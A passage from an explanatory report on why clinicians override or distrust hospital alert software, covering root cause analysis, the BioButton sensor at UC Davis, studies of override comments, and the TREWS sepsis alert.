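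It then writes causal statements, each of which links a cause to an effect and the effect to the event. In one of the guidance's examples, noise and activity in an emergency department distracted a doctor who was entering orders, which increased the likelihood of a wrong dose. Five rules apply:

- Show how the cause led to the effect.
- Describe what happened specifically, without words such as "poor" or "careless".
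- Give a preceding cause for every human error.
- Give a preceding cause for every breach of procedure.
- Count a failure to act as a cause only if the person had a duty to act.

The most important step is choosing what to change. The guidance ranks actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Fittings that cannot connect the wrong way; removing unnecessary steps; leaders taking a direct part |
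| Intermediate | Software changes; more staff or less work; checklists |
| Weaker | Training; new policies; warning labels and alarms; double checks |

Every analysis should produce at least one action from the top two rows. But the ranking is only a rough guide. It lists drug-interaction alerts as an intermediate action, even though clinicians override most of them.

Each action needs a deadline, one person in charge and a measure of success. A process measure shows whether the hospital made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether the change worked. The hospital must not use the findings to discipline anyone. If the team discovers a crime or a deliberately unsafe act, it hands the case to someone else. Keeping discipline separate is essential for studying overrides, because a nurse who expects a disciplinary letter is unlikely to explain why she ignored an alert.

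### When the event is distrust

Distrust can build up over months, unlike an accident, which happens at a particular time. An analysis would therefore start in response to a pattern, such as a very high override rate for one alert, a large difference between two wards, or a tool that staff have stopped opening. A grouped review suits such a pattern better than an investigation of one override. As a precedent outside AI, *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* used root cause analysis to find out why a falls prevention course was not being delivered and followed as designed.

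The timeline has to start before the first override, with the purchase of the tool and what managers promised it would do. The team can also read the comments clinicians type when they override an alert.

A bigger difference is that distrust may not be a problem at all. If nurses reject a bad tool, they are protecting patients, and a team that set out to make them more compliant would do harm. The team must therefore establish early on whether a real fault warrants the distrust. It could do this in three steps:

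1. Turn each complaint into a claim that evidence could disprove. "The alerts are useless" could become "fewer than one alert in 20 warns of a decline that nurses have not already noticed".
2. Check the claim against patients' records. Reviewers should examine a random sample of rejected alerts, accepted alerts and patients who got worse without any alert, and should judge each case without knowing what the nurse did.
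3. Check that the fault explains the distrust. If only one ward has the fault, staff there should trust the tool less than staff elsewhere, and their trust should recover after a repair.

If a complaint fails the second step, the team should ask how staff came to believe it. If the complaint is true but fails the third step, staff are right about the tool, but for reasons unrelated to its faults, perhaps because of bad rumours. Repairing the fault may then not change their minds. Even warranted distrust of a tool doesn't justify every override.

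### The BioButton at UC Davis

The BioButton is a coin-sized sensor that sticks to the upper left chest. It measures skin temperature, resting heart rate and resting breathing rate up to 1,440 times a day. Software raises an alert when the readings look abnormal. Galewitz (2024) reports in *Forget the nurse call button. Patients now stay connected by wearing one* that the FDA cleared the device in December 2022 for adults who are not in critical care.

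UC Davis Health and the manufacturer, BioIntelliSense, announced their partnership in May 2022 (UC Davis Health and BioIntelliSense, 2022) and launched the monitoring programme in November 2023 for patients in the bone marrow transplant and blood and cancer services. In the launch announcement, they called the programme "transformational" and promised early signs of decline that clinicians could act on. Jason Adams, a UC Davis physician, was more cautious about prediction, saying the sensor was allowing staff to work on AI that "may eventually anticipate bad outcomes".

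Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse who distrusted Epic's sepsis alerts, told Scientific American that the BioButton's alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed up alarms without finding a problem. Beebe represents the nurses' union at the hospital and had asked for a formal meeting with managers before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. She says managers had few clear answers and treated nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology.

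Managers told the nurses that the device could help detect haemorrhagic stroke, or bleeding in the brain, early. Beebe objected that heart rate, breathing and temperature change late in such a stroke. The earlier signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, none of which the BioButton measured.

Beebe says the hospital stopped using the BioButton after about a year because nurses noticed the sickest patients' decline much faster than it did. UC Davis Health says only that it tested the device alongside its existing monitors and chose not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Both explanations could be true, but the hospital's statement doesn't confirm that the alerts were vague or inaccurate, since an accurate device could still duplicate monitors the hospital already had.

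The public account of the nurses' distrust comes almost entirely from Beebe. UC Davis has not published how often its nurses ignored the alerts, so it is unclear how many of them shared her view.

### Were the complaints justified?

The best evidence about the alerts is *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (2024), which covers 11,977 stays at two other hospitals, in Texas and Oklahoma. Four of its six authors worked for BioIntelliSense and it had no control group, so it is more likely to overstate the device's performance than to understate it.

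The study counted an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a death as a deterioration. The device raised an alert in the 24 hours before 73% of deteriorations in Texas and 66% in Oklahoma. It also raised alerts on 34% and 28%, respectively, of the days when a patient did not deteriorate.

Deteriorations were rare, so false alarms greatly outnumbered correct ones. In Texas, alerts preceded 90 deteriorations, but patients who did not deteriorate had about 5,500 days with an alert. If a nurse checked the patient once on each day with an alert, she would make about 62 checks for every deterioration the device flagged in Texas, and about 99 in Oklahoma. At five minutes a check, that is between five and eight hours of work per flagged deterioration, and some of these deteriorations would have been obvious without the device. These figures fit Beebe's experience of false alarms.

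Some apparent false alarms were useful, however. Over about six months, staff in Texas recorded 114 patients whose doctors changed an order or made a new diagnosis after an alert, including cases of sepsis and an irregular heartbeat. If early treatment prevented a deterioration, the study would have counted the alert as false. But even if all 114 alerts were correct, about 96% of the days with an alert in Texas would still count as false alarms. The percentage may have been different at UC Davis, where the patients were probably sicker.

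The other complaints vary in strength. At the Texas and Oklahoma hospitals, the software sorted alerts into types, such as a high breathing rate or a rise of at least 30% over a few hours. A nurse at a central station saw the alert type and read the patient's record before contacting the bedside. The system could therefore supply specifics, so if UC Davis nurses didn't get them, the problem may have been how the hospital delivered the alerts.

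The worry about body types may have been unfounded. In a summary published by the FDA (2024), BioIntelliSense reports testing a later, reusable version of the sensor on 52 adults, a third of them obese. That version met its accuracy targets for heart and breathing rates in every weight group. But the FDA released the summary ten months after the UC Davis launch, and the test didn't assess whether the alerts were useful. The nurses were entitled to an answer at the time, so their distrust of the managers' preparation could have been warranted even if the sensor worked equally well on everyone.

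The complaint about response times also concerns the hospital, because the hospital decides how quickly a nurse must come. The hospital may have influenced the number of alerts too. On the later version, clinicians set the limits that trigger an alert, and if the UC Davis version worked the same way, some of the false alarms came from the hospital's settings.

The stroke complaint looks strongest, if Beebe remembers the claim correctly. The launch announcement doesn't mention strokes, and the FDA's summary lists no measurement that would reveal the early signs she described. In the Texas and Oklahoma data, most of the deteriorations that came without an alert also involved problems the sensor didn't measure, either low blood oxygen or low blood pressure.

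### Three causes in the tool and the rollout

A team could turn these complaints into causal statements. For the vague alerts, it might write: *Alerts reached nurses without naming the vital sign that had changed or its value, so nurses could not tell what to check, which increased the likelihood that they would ignore a correct alert.*

Copies of the alerts as they appeared at the bedside would show whether the first part is true. The team could test the rest by comparing alerts that happened to include more detail with those that didn't. If nurses ignored both kinds equally often, the missing detail was not the reason.

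On response times, the statement might be: *The unit began using the device without a set response time or a person assigned to screen alerts, so every alert interrupted a bedside nurse who had to guess its urgency, which increased the likelihood that she would put off or ignore a correct one.*

The unit's written procedures and staffing records would confirm or refute this. Public accounts don't describe UC Davis's arrangements, so it may have had someone screening alerts. Under the fifth rule of causation, the team could not list a slow response as a cause if nobody had told the nurses how fast to respond.

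The stroke claim leads to a statement about credibility: *Managers told nurses that the device could detect strokes early, although it measured none of the early signs, so nurses doubted the managers' other claims, which increased the likelihood that they would ignore a correct alert.*

Training slides and emails would show what managers had said. The team could then compare nurses who heard the claim with nurses who joined the unit later and didn't hear it. If both groups distrusted the alerts equally, the claim probably contributed little to the distrust, however wrong it was.

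### If the nurses were mistaken

Beebe could have reported her experience honestly and still have been wrong about the device. In Texas and Oklahoma, when there was an alert in the day before a patient deteriorated, the first typically came 16 or 17 hours ahead. A nurse who checked the patient within minutes might find nothing wrong, and she might have gone home by the time the patient got worse. A correct early warning would then look to her like a false alarm. She would also be more likely to remember the patients whose decline she noticed first than those whose decline she missed.

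The rules require a cause for this error too: *Nurses did not learn what happened to patients in the day after an alert, so correct early alerts looked false, which increased the likelihood that nurses would ignore later ones.*

To test this, reviewers could take every patient who deteriorated and compare the time of the first alert with the time a nurse first recorded a concern. If the alerts usually came first, and did so more often than chance would explain, the nurses were wrong to think they were faster. Chance matters because a device that raises alerts on a third of ordinary days will often alert first by luck.

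Nurses could also have distrusted the device before it raised any alerts. Beebe had doubts before the rollout, and her union is critical of AI. A survey taken before the launch would help separate this earlier distrust from any caused by faults in the alerts.

Experience at Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, gives this explanation some support. A nurse manager there told Galewitz that some staff had been nervous about relying on the BioButton, but that testing showed it was accurate and "the staff loves it". Bedside nurses might disagree. Houston also has staff in a remote control room who screen the alerts. One technician, who was watching 446 patients, checked the patient's record for an obvious explanation before deciding whether to call the ward. Houston's nurses may have been happier because they received fewer false alarms, which would support the statement about screening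 instead.

UC Davis's finding of no clear advantage is some evidence that the nurses were not mistaken. It is not conclusive, because the hospital has not published its comparison, and its statement mentions the existing monitors but not the nurses' own observations.

### What the hospital could have changed

Each suspected cause calls for a different repair:

| Suspected cause | Action | Strength | Measure |
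|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts lacked detail | Show the vital sign, its value and its recent trend in every alert | Intermediate | Share of correct alerts that lead to a prompt check |
| No response time or screening | Set a response time and have a monitoring nurse screen alerts | Intermediate | Alerts per patient per day that reach the bedside, and the share that change care |
| Unsupported stroke claim | Have senior managers and ward nurses review the evidence for every claimed use before launch | Stronger, if leaders take a direct part | Share of claims with evidence behind them |
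| No feedback on alerts | Send nurses a weekly report on what happened after each alert | Intermediate | Gap between nurses' estimate of how often alerts are right and the true figure |

A better test than the override rate is whether nurses act on more of the correct alerts without spending more time on false ones. A hospital can lower its override rate simply by pressing staff to comply, as naviHealth reportedly did with its care coordinators.

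Training nurses to trust the device would have been the easiest response but probably the worst, because it would have encouraged automation bias if the complaints were justified. The guidance also ranks training among the weaker actions and removing an unnecessary step among the stronger ones. If the BioButton added nothing to the existing monitors, the hospital chose the strongest fix available when it stopped using the device.

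### Criticisms of the method

Hospitals have used root cause analysis for three decades, but there is little evidence that it works. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports that researchers have not rigorously studied its effectiveness. According to *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, international bodies still recommended it as of July 2026, despite doubts about whether it stops accidents from recurring.

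Results are probably disappointing partly because teams choose weak repairs. In a scoping review of local investigations, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, less than 7% of recommendations were strong or aimed at the system. *It’s time to step it up* cites a review of 302 root cause analyses in which most solutions were training, changes to a process or reminders of policy. *Our first review* describes a case in Hong Kong in which unclear communication led to a wrong dose of an antibiotic. The investigators never established what had been unclear, and recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

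Teams also tend to stop their analysis at the people involved. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* found that 47% of the contributing factors investigators identified concerned individuals, mostly the care team, and that 23% of investigations identified no contributing factors. An analysis of distrust could easily make the same mistake by naming nurses' resistance to technology as the cause and recommending a training session.

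The search for a single cause is another weakness. Many teams use the "five whys", in which they ask why something happened, then why that happened, and so on. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, argues that the technique's popularity does not rest on evidence that it works. The BioButton shows how arbitrary the result can be. An investigator who asks why nurses ignored an alert may hear that it was vague and recommend a software change. Another may hear that nurses no longer believed their managers and trace the problem to the stroke claim. Both explanations are plausible, but each omits the other cause.

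Hindsight adds to the problem, because anyone who investigates the BioButton today knows that the hospital dropped it. That knowledge makes the nurses' complaints seem more justified than they might have seemed after a successful trial. A team can limit this bias by writing down in advance what would refute each causal statement, and by hiding the outcome from the people who judge whether an alert deserved a response.

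### England's replacement and the replies

NHS England, which leads the health service in England, has moved away from root cause analysis. In August 2022 it published the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (Herlihey and Fowler, 2022, *A new approach to patient safety incident response*), which replaces rules from 2015. In it, NHS England rejects methods that assume a "simplistic, linear identification of a single cause". It expected organisations to adopt the framework by autumn 2023 (Clinical Services Journal, *New Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) published*).

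NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) gives the reasons. Citing *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017), it concludes that root cause analysis has consistently failed to deliver benefits of the scale and quality needed. Investigators should instead examine how people, tasks, technology, surroundings and the wider organisation affect one another, and study everyday work, including how staff adapt when nothing goes wrong. For a tool like the BioButton, that would mean watching nurses deal with ordinary alerts as well as reviewing the ones they wrongly ignored.

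The new framework also offers quicker methods than a full investigation. In an after-action review, staff discuss what they expected to happen, what did happen, why the two differed and what they can learn. UC Davis could have held one a month into its trial, when there was still time to change the alerts. If a hospital already understands a problem, NHS England lets it focus on fixing it instead of investigating again.

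It isn't yet clear whether this works better. An evaluation of the framework began in May 2022, and NHS England plans to use the findings to revise it. England's health safety investigators found that staff welcomed the change but needed more resources and support, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*. Their approval is encouraging, but it doesn't show that accidents have fallen.

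Defenders of root cause analysis reply that the critics are describing bad practice. *Trolling the RCA* (2017), from the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, argues that the method "is not dead". The National Patient Safety Foundation criticised the name in 2015 because it implies a single cause, and advised teams to look for several contributing factors and choose stronger actions. A team that followed this advice would do much of what NHS England now asks for. But many hospitals apply the method badly, so it is still a poor choice for a hospital without trained investigators, even if experts can use it well.

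Some criticism of root cause analysis applies less to distrust than to accidents. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of mental health care, cites research that finds the method ill-suited to rare and complex events such as suicide. It also reports praise for the method as systematic and unthreatening to staff. A ward can produce hundreds of alerts in a month, so a hospital can test a suspected cause of distrust by changing one feature of the alerts on some wards and comparing those wards with the others, which investigators of a single death cannot do.

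There appears to be no published example from 2025 or 2026 of a hospital using root cause analysis to explain why clinicians distrust an AI tool. A hospital that tried it would be testing the method as well as the tool. It would need to record how staff responded to correct and incorrect alerts before making any changes. Otherwise, it could not tell whether the analysis had improved their decisions or only their opinion of the software.

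## What override comments revealed about faulty alerts

Many alerts let clinicians type a comment when overriding them. Partners HealthCare, the hospital network now called Mass General Brigham, stored these comments for audits but did not routinely use them to fix the software. Then a student researcher reading through overrides noticed that some comments were angry. The informatics team investigated several of the alerts that had provoked these comments and found faults, which the comments helped to explain.

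The systematic study that followed, *Cranky comments* by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, appeared online in December 2018. It covered only rule-based alerts.

### Broken, improvable and sound rules

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules each raised at least one alert. Aaron and colleagues examined the 120 rules that had attracted ten or more comments. They drew up to 50 comments per rule at random, and one reviewer checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then assessed the findings for each rule, and the two settled any disagreements. They sorted the rules as follows:

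- A rule was broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's own stated logic.
- A rule was improvable if it followed its logic, but that logic had at least once ignored an important fact in the chart.
- A rule was sound if the reviewers found neither problem.

The researchers examined 120 of the 282 active rules and judged 62 broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all active rules. The lower figure, often quoted as 26%, is a minimum because nobody examined the other 162 rules. It doesn't measure the share of alerts that were wrong, since a single misfire was enough for a rule to count as broken.

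### Three ways to rank the rules

Checking thousands of comments against charts is slow, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways for a computer to rank the rules by how likely they were to be faulty.

The simplest method used comment frequency, the share of a rule's alerts that drew a comment. Another ranked rules by the share of their comments that contained any word, phrase or punctuation from a list chosen to suggest irritation. The last was a Naive Bayes classifier, which learns from labelled examples how often each word appears in each category, then uses those frequencies to estimate the category of a new comment from its words. A reviewer trained it by labelling ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not.

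| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12 or 13 | 0.50 |
| Comment frequency | 8 | 0.49 |
| Irritated words | 16 | 0.72 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.74 |

The AUC measures how well each method ranked faulty rules above sound ones. Comment frequency was useless, probably because clinicians also use the comment box to record ordinary clinical reasons. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and needed far less work. Partners dropped the classifier and began sending its alert team a daily email of every comment, highlighting those that expressed irritation.

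These results probably overstate how well both successful methods work. The reviewers looked for faults by following up comments, so they were likely to judge a faulty rule sound if its comments contained no complaint. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the methods directly predict only which rules a reviewer would investigate. They also built the word list from the same collection of comments, so it might work less well in another hospital.

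### From a comment to a cause

An override comment is a claim about one patient, which a reviewer can check against the chart. The reviewer can then compare the chart with the alert's rule and look for other alerts with the same mismatch.

One Partners rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was supposed to fire if the patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been tested for 90 days. One clinician objected, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). Investigators found that the potassium field sometimes contained text, such as "hemolyzed", meaning that red blood cells in the sample had burst. The rule was designed to read numbers, so text made it fire even when potassium was not low.

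The team changed the rule so that it fired only for a numeric result below 3.0, and alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. But as described, that change would also have ended the warnings for patients with no recent test. The hospital may have wanted some of those alerts, so a fall in volume doesn't prove that a repair worked.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The drug database classed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", a category the rule did not check.

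Carvedilol caused the same problem in an alert for heart surgery patients, according to *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022), which covers Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. A comment that the patient "already received beta blocker" led the team to discover that carvedilol was missing from the alert's list of drugs. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

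### Comments on a blood pressure alert

Some comments show that an alert came at the wrong time or went to the wrong person. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease at 15 primary care clinics. Doctors had to accept the alert, postpone it or override it with a reason. They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and typed 98 comments.

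Samal and colleagues sorted the comments by the "five rights" of decision support: the right information should reach the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time. Three of the comments show how this sorting narrows the search for a cause:

| Comment | What was wrong | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "angioedema to ACE!" | Information | The patient's allergy list |
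| "Not PCP" | Person | The rule that selects who receives the alert |
| "Never met him yet. This field is too early" | Time | The event that triggers the alert |

The first comment refers to a dangerous swelling caused by ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs. The designers had programmed the alert to suggest a different drug if the patient had a recorded allergy to them. If it suggested an ACE inhibitor anyway, probably nobody had entered the reaction in the allergy list. The fix would then be to correct the patient's record, because the rule had worked correctly on incomplete data.

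The third comment arose because the alert fired when the doctor opened the chart, often before the conversation with the patient had begun. The designers chose that moment because doctors' routines varied, and it was the only consistent point at which a doctor could still prescribe the drug. Samal and colleagues call the timing a major problem because the doctor could not continue without responding to the alert.

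The menu of reasons was less informative than the comments. In 650 of the 742 overrides, doctors chose to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Samal and colleagues infer from this that doctors had understood the advice and had good reasons to wait. They may be right, but the only other choices were a different dose and "other", so a doctor who thought the alert was wrong could not select that as a reason.

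Some doctors apparently dismissed an alert and later ordered what it had recommended, so an override did not necessarily mean that the alert had failed. In the randomised trial that produced these data, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts received treatment or tests in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not see them.

### Screening 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic

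Hospitals can also look for faulty alerts by counting overrides. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at Mayo Clinic hospitals, using data from January to June 2023. They left out drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of the overrides.

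A panel of more than 30 specialists reviewed the most problematic alerts. Staff had overridden 99% of the reminders to verify a patient's home medicines, and the panel attributed this to the alert firing if a physician opened the medicines list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff also overrode 98% of the alerts about suicidal thoughts, which relied on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission.

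Around half of the interruptions involved regulation or compliance. Such an alert can annoy almost everyone and still serve the hospital's purpose, so fixing it may depend on whether the regulation requires an interruption.

The panel did not recognise one alert whose overrides had risen sharply in April 2023. It warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Al Wahsh and colleagues carried out a root cause analysis with two groups. The technical group found no logic errors or recent software changes. The other group, which included clinical staff and managers from the site with the most overrides, found several causes outside the code.

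The Mayo Clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The alert began as a surveillance tool for infection control staff, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses, who thought the task was outside their job. Many of the nurses at that site were also new. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff alone, but they give no override figures from after a redesign, so it is unclear how much this helped.

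An engineer who read only the code would have found nothing wrong with this alert. A search for the most overridden alerts would miss a rule that fired only 50 times a month but was wrong every time. A clinician could expose that rule by writing an override comment.

### What silence means

Clinicians rarely leave override comments. Rubins and colleagues counted them on 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. If Vanderbilt clinicians were no more likely to comment on a misfire than on any other alert, a fault would have to cause about 330 misfires to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one comment. Clinicians are probably more likely to comment when an alert is wrong, but rare faults could still go unreported for years.

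Large, sudden faults are much easier to catch. At one of the two health systems, somebody temporarily set an alert about antidepressants and anaesthesia to fire for every adult, to make it easier to take a screenshot. The change accidentally went live. Complaints arrived through the alert's feedback link within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the fault within four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

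Even legible comments may not help find faults in alerts. In the Riyadh hospitals, Alsaidan and colleagues found comments that recorded who had approved the order but not why, such as "allowed by doctor", and others that only cited a protocol.

An override without a comment could mean that the clinician thought the alert was reasonable but didn't suit this patient. It could also mean that the clinician had complained before, heard nothing and given up. If more clinicians give up, complaints fall and the alert appears to be improving. A hospital can tell the difference only by checking a random sample of these overrides against patients' charts and asking staff about them. Override comments also can't reveal when an alert failed to fire, because the clinician had nothing to override.

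### Models with no faulty rule

The methods in these studies suit software whose logic a person can read. Wells and Park contrast learned models with fixed scores set by experts. A reviewer can trace a wrong result from a fixed score to a particular criterion, but a learned model may combine hundreds of weak signals, so a wrong prediction may have no single faulty rule behind it. Rubins and colleagues left predictive models out of their study because neither health system had set up equivalent feedback for those models.

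Wrong predictions are also normal for these models, so staff could truthfully write "not septic" on most sepsis alerts without telling the hospital anything new.

Comments become more useful when many of them describe the same kind of patient. Suppose several nurses write that the patient has just had surgery. The team could then review 200 sepsis alerts on such patients. If one in five of the model's alerts is usually correct, they would expect about 40 true cases. Finding only ten would show that the model performs badly on this group, even if nobody could explain why. The hospital could then raise the alert threshold for those patients, stop using the score on them or ask the developer to retrain the model.

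Some faults in the systems around a learned model are as easy to trace as faults in a rule. Text entered in a potassium field can corrupt a model's input too, and a hospital can send a good prediction to the wrong nurse. A reviewer should rule out these causes before concluding that the model is at fault.

Better explanations may not make alerts more accurate. Staff at one of the health systems that Rubins and colleagues studied kept objecting that patients flagged by rule-based sepsis alerts did not have sepsis. The team added to each alert the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results that had triggered it. Clinicians seemed to like the change, but the alerts fired as often as before, and the study does not report whether staff became better at telling true alerts from false ones.

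### Whether watched staff write candidly

Override comments are useful as evidence only if staff write what they think. Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, describes a September 2026 survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. Tracking could make nurses less candid, but this finding doesn't show that they censor their override comments, since a nurse who feels watched by a location badge may still comment freely on an alert.

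The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) offers more direct evidence that tracking changes what nurses say. An advice-line nurse describes wanting to comfort an elderly caller who had just learned she had terminal cancer, but holding back for fear of a lower monthly performance score and a reprimand. Pa Vue, another Kaiser nurse and a union representative, said she had seen nurses receive lower scores for following their professional judgment instead of the software's recommendations.

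Seven current and former nurses, some of them anonymous, gave these accounts as their union prepared to negotiate a contract. Kaiser says its contact centre tools have human oversight and that it doesn't use average call length to assess performance. It declined to answer questions about using AI to evaluate nurses. In its testimony, the Minnesota Nurses Association similarly warns that constant surveillance creates fear and mistrust and could lead to discipline (MNA, 2025).

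The comments are some evidence that clinicians did not generally keep quiet about faulty alerts. At Partners, one clinician told the beta blocker alert "you are stupid". People wrote "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP." even though most users of the records system could read the override comments that Rubins and colleagues studied, and comments sent through the separate feedback link reached the team with the writer's name attached.

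But these comments come only from clinicians who chose to write them. Criticizing software is also safer than explaining a decision that might turn out badly. A nurse may readily write that an alert is useless but hesitate to write that she ignored it because she had six other patients. Tracking could therefore leave many complaints about software while removing evidence about workload, staffing and clinicians' own mistakes, which a root cause analysis also needs.

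None of these studies compared comments before and after staff learned that managers were tracking overrides. A hospital could test the effect of tracking by hiding staff names from managers on some randomly chosen wards and comparing how many usable comments staff wrote there and on the other wards.

### A record for learning

A hospital can learn from overrides without ranking the people who make them. A minimal record would need about six items:

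| What to record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| The alert's version, the time and the event that triggered it | Bad timing, and faults introduced by an update |
| The data the software used and the message it displayed | Errors in data or logic |
| The recipient's role and type of ward | Alerts sent to the wrong people |
| Whether the recipient accepted, rejected or postponed the alert | Differences in the response to right and wrong advice |
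| A reason from a short menu, with an optional comment | Causes that the other data don't show |
| What later happened to the patient | Whether the alert was right |

The menu of override reasons should include "the alert is wrong", "right, but not for this patient", "not my responsibility" and "wrong time". The hospital should record the same details for accepted alerts, except the reason for rejection. Otherwise it would learn about good advice that staff rejected but not about bad advice that they followed.

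Removing names completely would prevent staff from asking clinicians about their comments. At a small community hospital, a clinician complained that an alert about a patient's "primary team" was unhelpful. The informatics team contacted the clinician and learned that this hospital did not assign patients to such teams, so the alert fired for every patient. Hospitals could keep names in a separate file that only the safety team can open, and delete each name once the team has asked its questions. Markey's bill may or may not allow this. Managers would see only pooled results, and none for groups so small that they could guess who was involved.

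Ranking individuals would be unreliable anyway. Suppose a nurse receives 20 sepsis alerts a month, four of them correct, and she tends to reject a quarter of the correct ones. By chance alone, she would reject none of them in about a third of months and two or more in about a quarter. A manager comparing monthly scores would praise her in some months and reprimand her in others for the same behaviour. If a clinician's decision seriously harms a patient, the hospital can review the case as it would if no software had been involved.

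Staff also need to know who reads the comments. Rubins and colleagues found that clinicians responded to an alert about metal implants with notes such as "please discuss with patient", which never reached the staff performing the scan. Some users typed their passwords into the comment box. A line beside the box could explain that comments go to the alert team, not to anyone treating the patient, and that managers will not see the writer's name. The hospital shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court may order it to produce the record.

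Staff may doubt the promise. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, a union official complains that hospitals don't always tell nurses about new AI tools even where a contract requires it. Prompt replies may convince staff more than a policy would. Rubins and colleagues report that staff were often grateful to learn somebody had read their feedback. Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, and up to half an hour more checking charts. A hospital that can't spare that much time could start with the irritated comments.

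## Two systems clinicians could overrule and still used

Staff may still ignore a faulty alert after a hospital repairs it. But clinicians have made heavy use of at least two systems whose advice they could reject. TREWS is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, and AI Consult is a language-model tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. The evidence that clinicians used these systems is stronger than the evidence that patients benefited.

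### How clinicians answered TREWS alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from patterns in five years of records from three hospitals. When it raised an alert, clinicians could confirm or dismiss it on a page in the patient's record. They kept the final say over diagnosis and treatment.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, and entered at least 73% of those evaluations within three hours of the alert. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700, and left about 17,400 unconfirmed.

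Clinicians therefore disagreed with TREWS more often than they agreed with it. An override rate alone would have made the system look unpopular, but clinicians kept responding to its alerts. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to the October 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Acknowledging an alert and evaluating it are different measures, but the gap between the two systems is large.

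Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly thought the software just checked whether vital signs had crossed fixed limits. They trusted TREWS anyway, because they had watched it work on their own patients, because colleagues recommended it, or because they had read how its developers tested it. It also replaced an alert that one physician called "irritating", which kept prompting doctors to order another lactate test even after they had ruled out sepsis.

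After clinicians gave feedback, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that a doctor who went to the bedside could find something to verify. This probably helped, though it gave doctors somewhat less warning. At UC Davis, by contrast, a correct BioButton alert could have come many hours before a nurse could see anything wrong, and so could have looked false.

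The interviews come from one hospital, and the clinicians were not uniformly enthusiastic. Some feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. Several worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed, which would take away the freedom that made TREWS acceptable to them.

### What the mortality comparison can show

TREWS is best known for a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues, which covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. According to the summary in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it would have prevented about one death for every 30 patients who received it.

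But the study did not assign patients at random, and *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, classes it as a cohort study. TREWS was running for every patient in the comparison, but clinicians responded faster for some than for others. They may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway. They may have responded more slowly to patients with confusing symptoms or several illnesses, who were more likely to die regardless. Statistical adjustment can allow for differences that hospitals record, such as age, but not for those they don't, such as how busy a nurse was.

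The comparison therefore supports responding promptly to a correct sepsis alert, but it can't show how many patients would have died if the hospitals had never installed TREWS. A benefit is plausible, since *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* cites research in which antibiotics started 1.85 hours sooner with TREWS. The systematic review reports that in a randomised trial of a different machine learning alert in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care.

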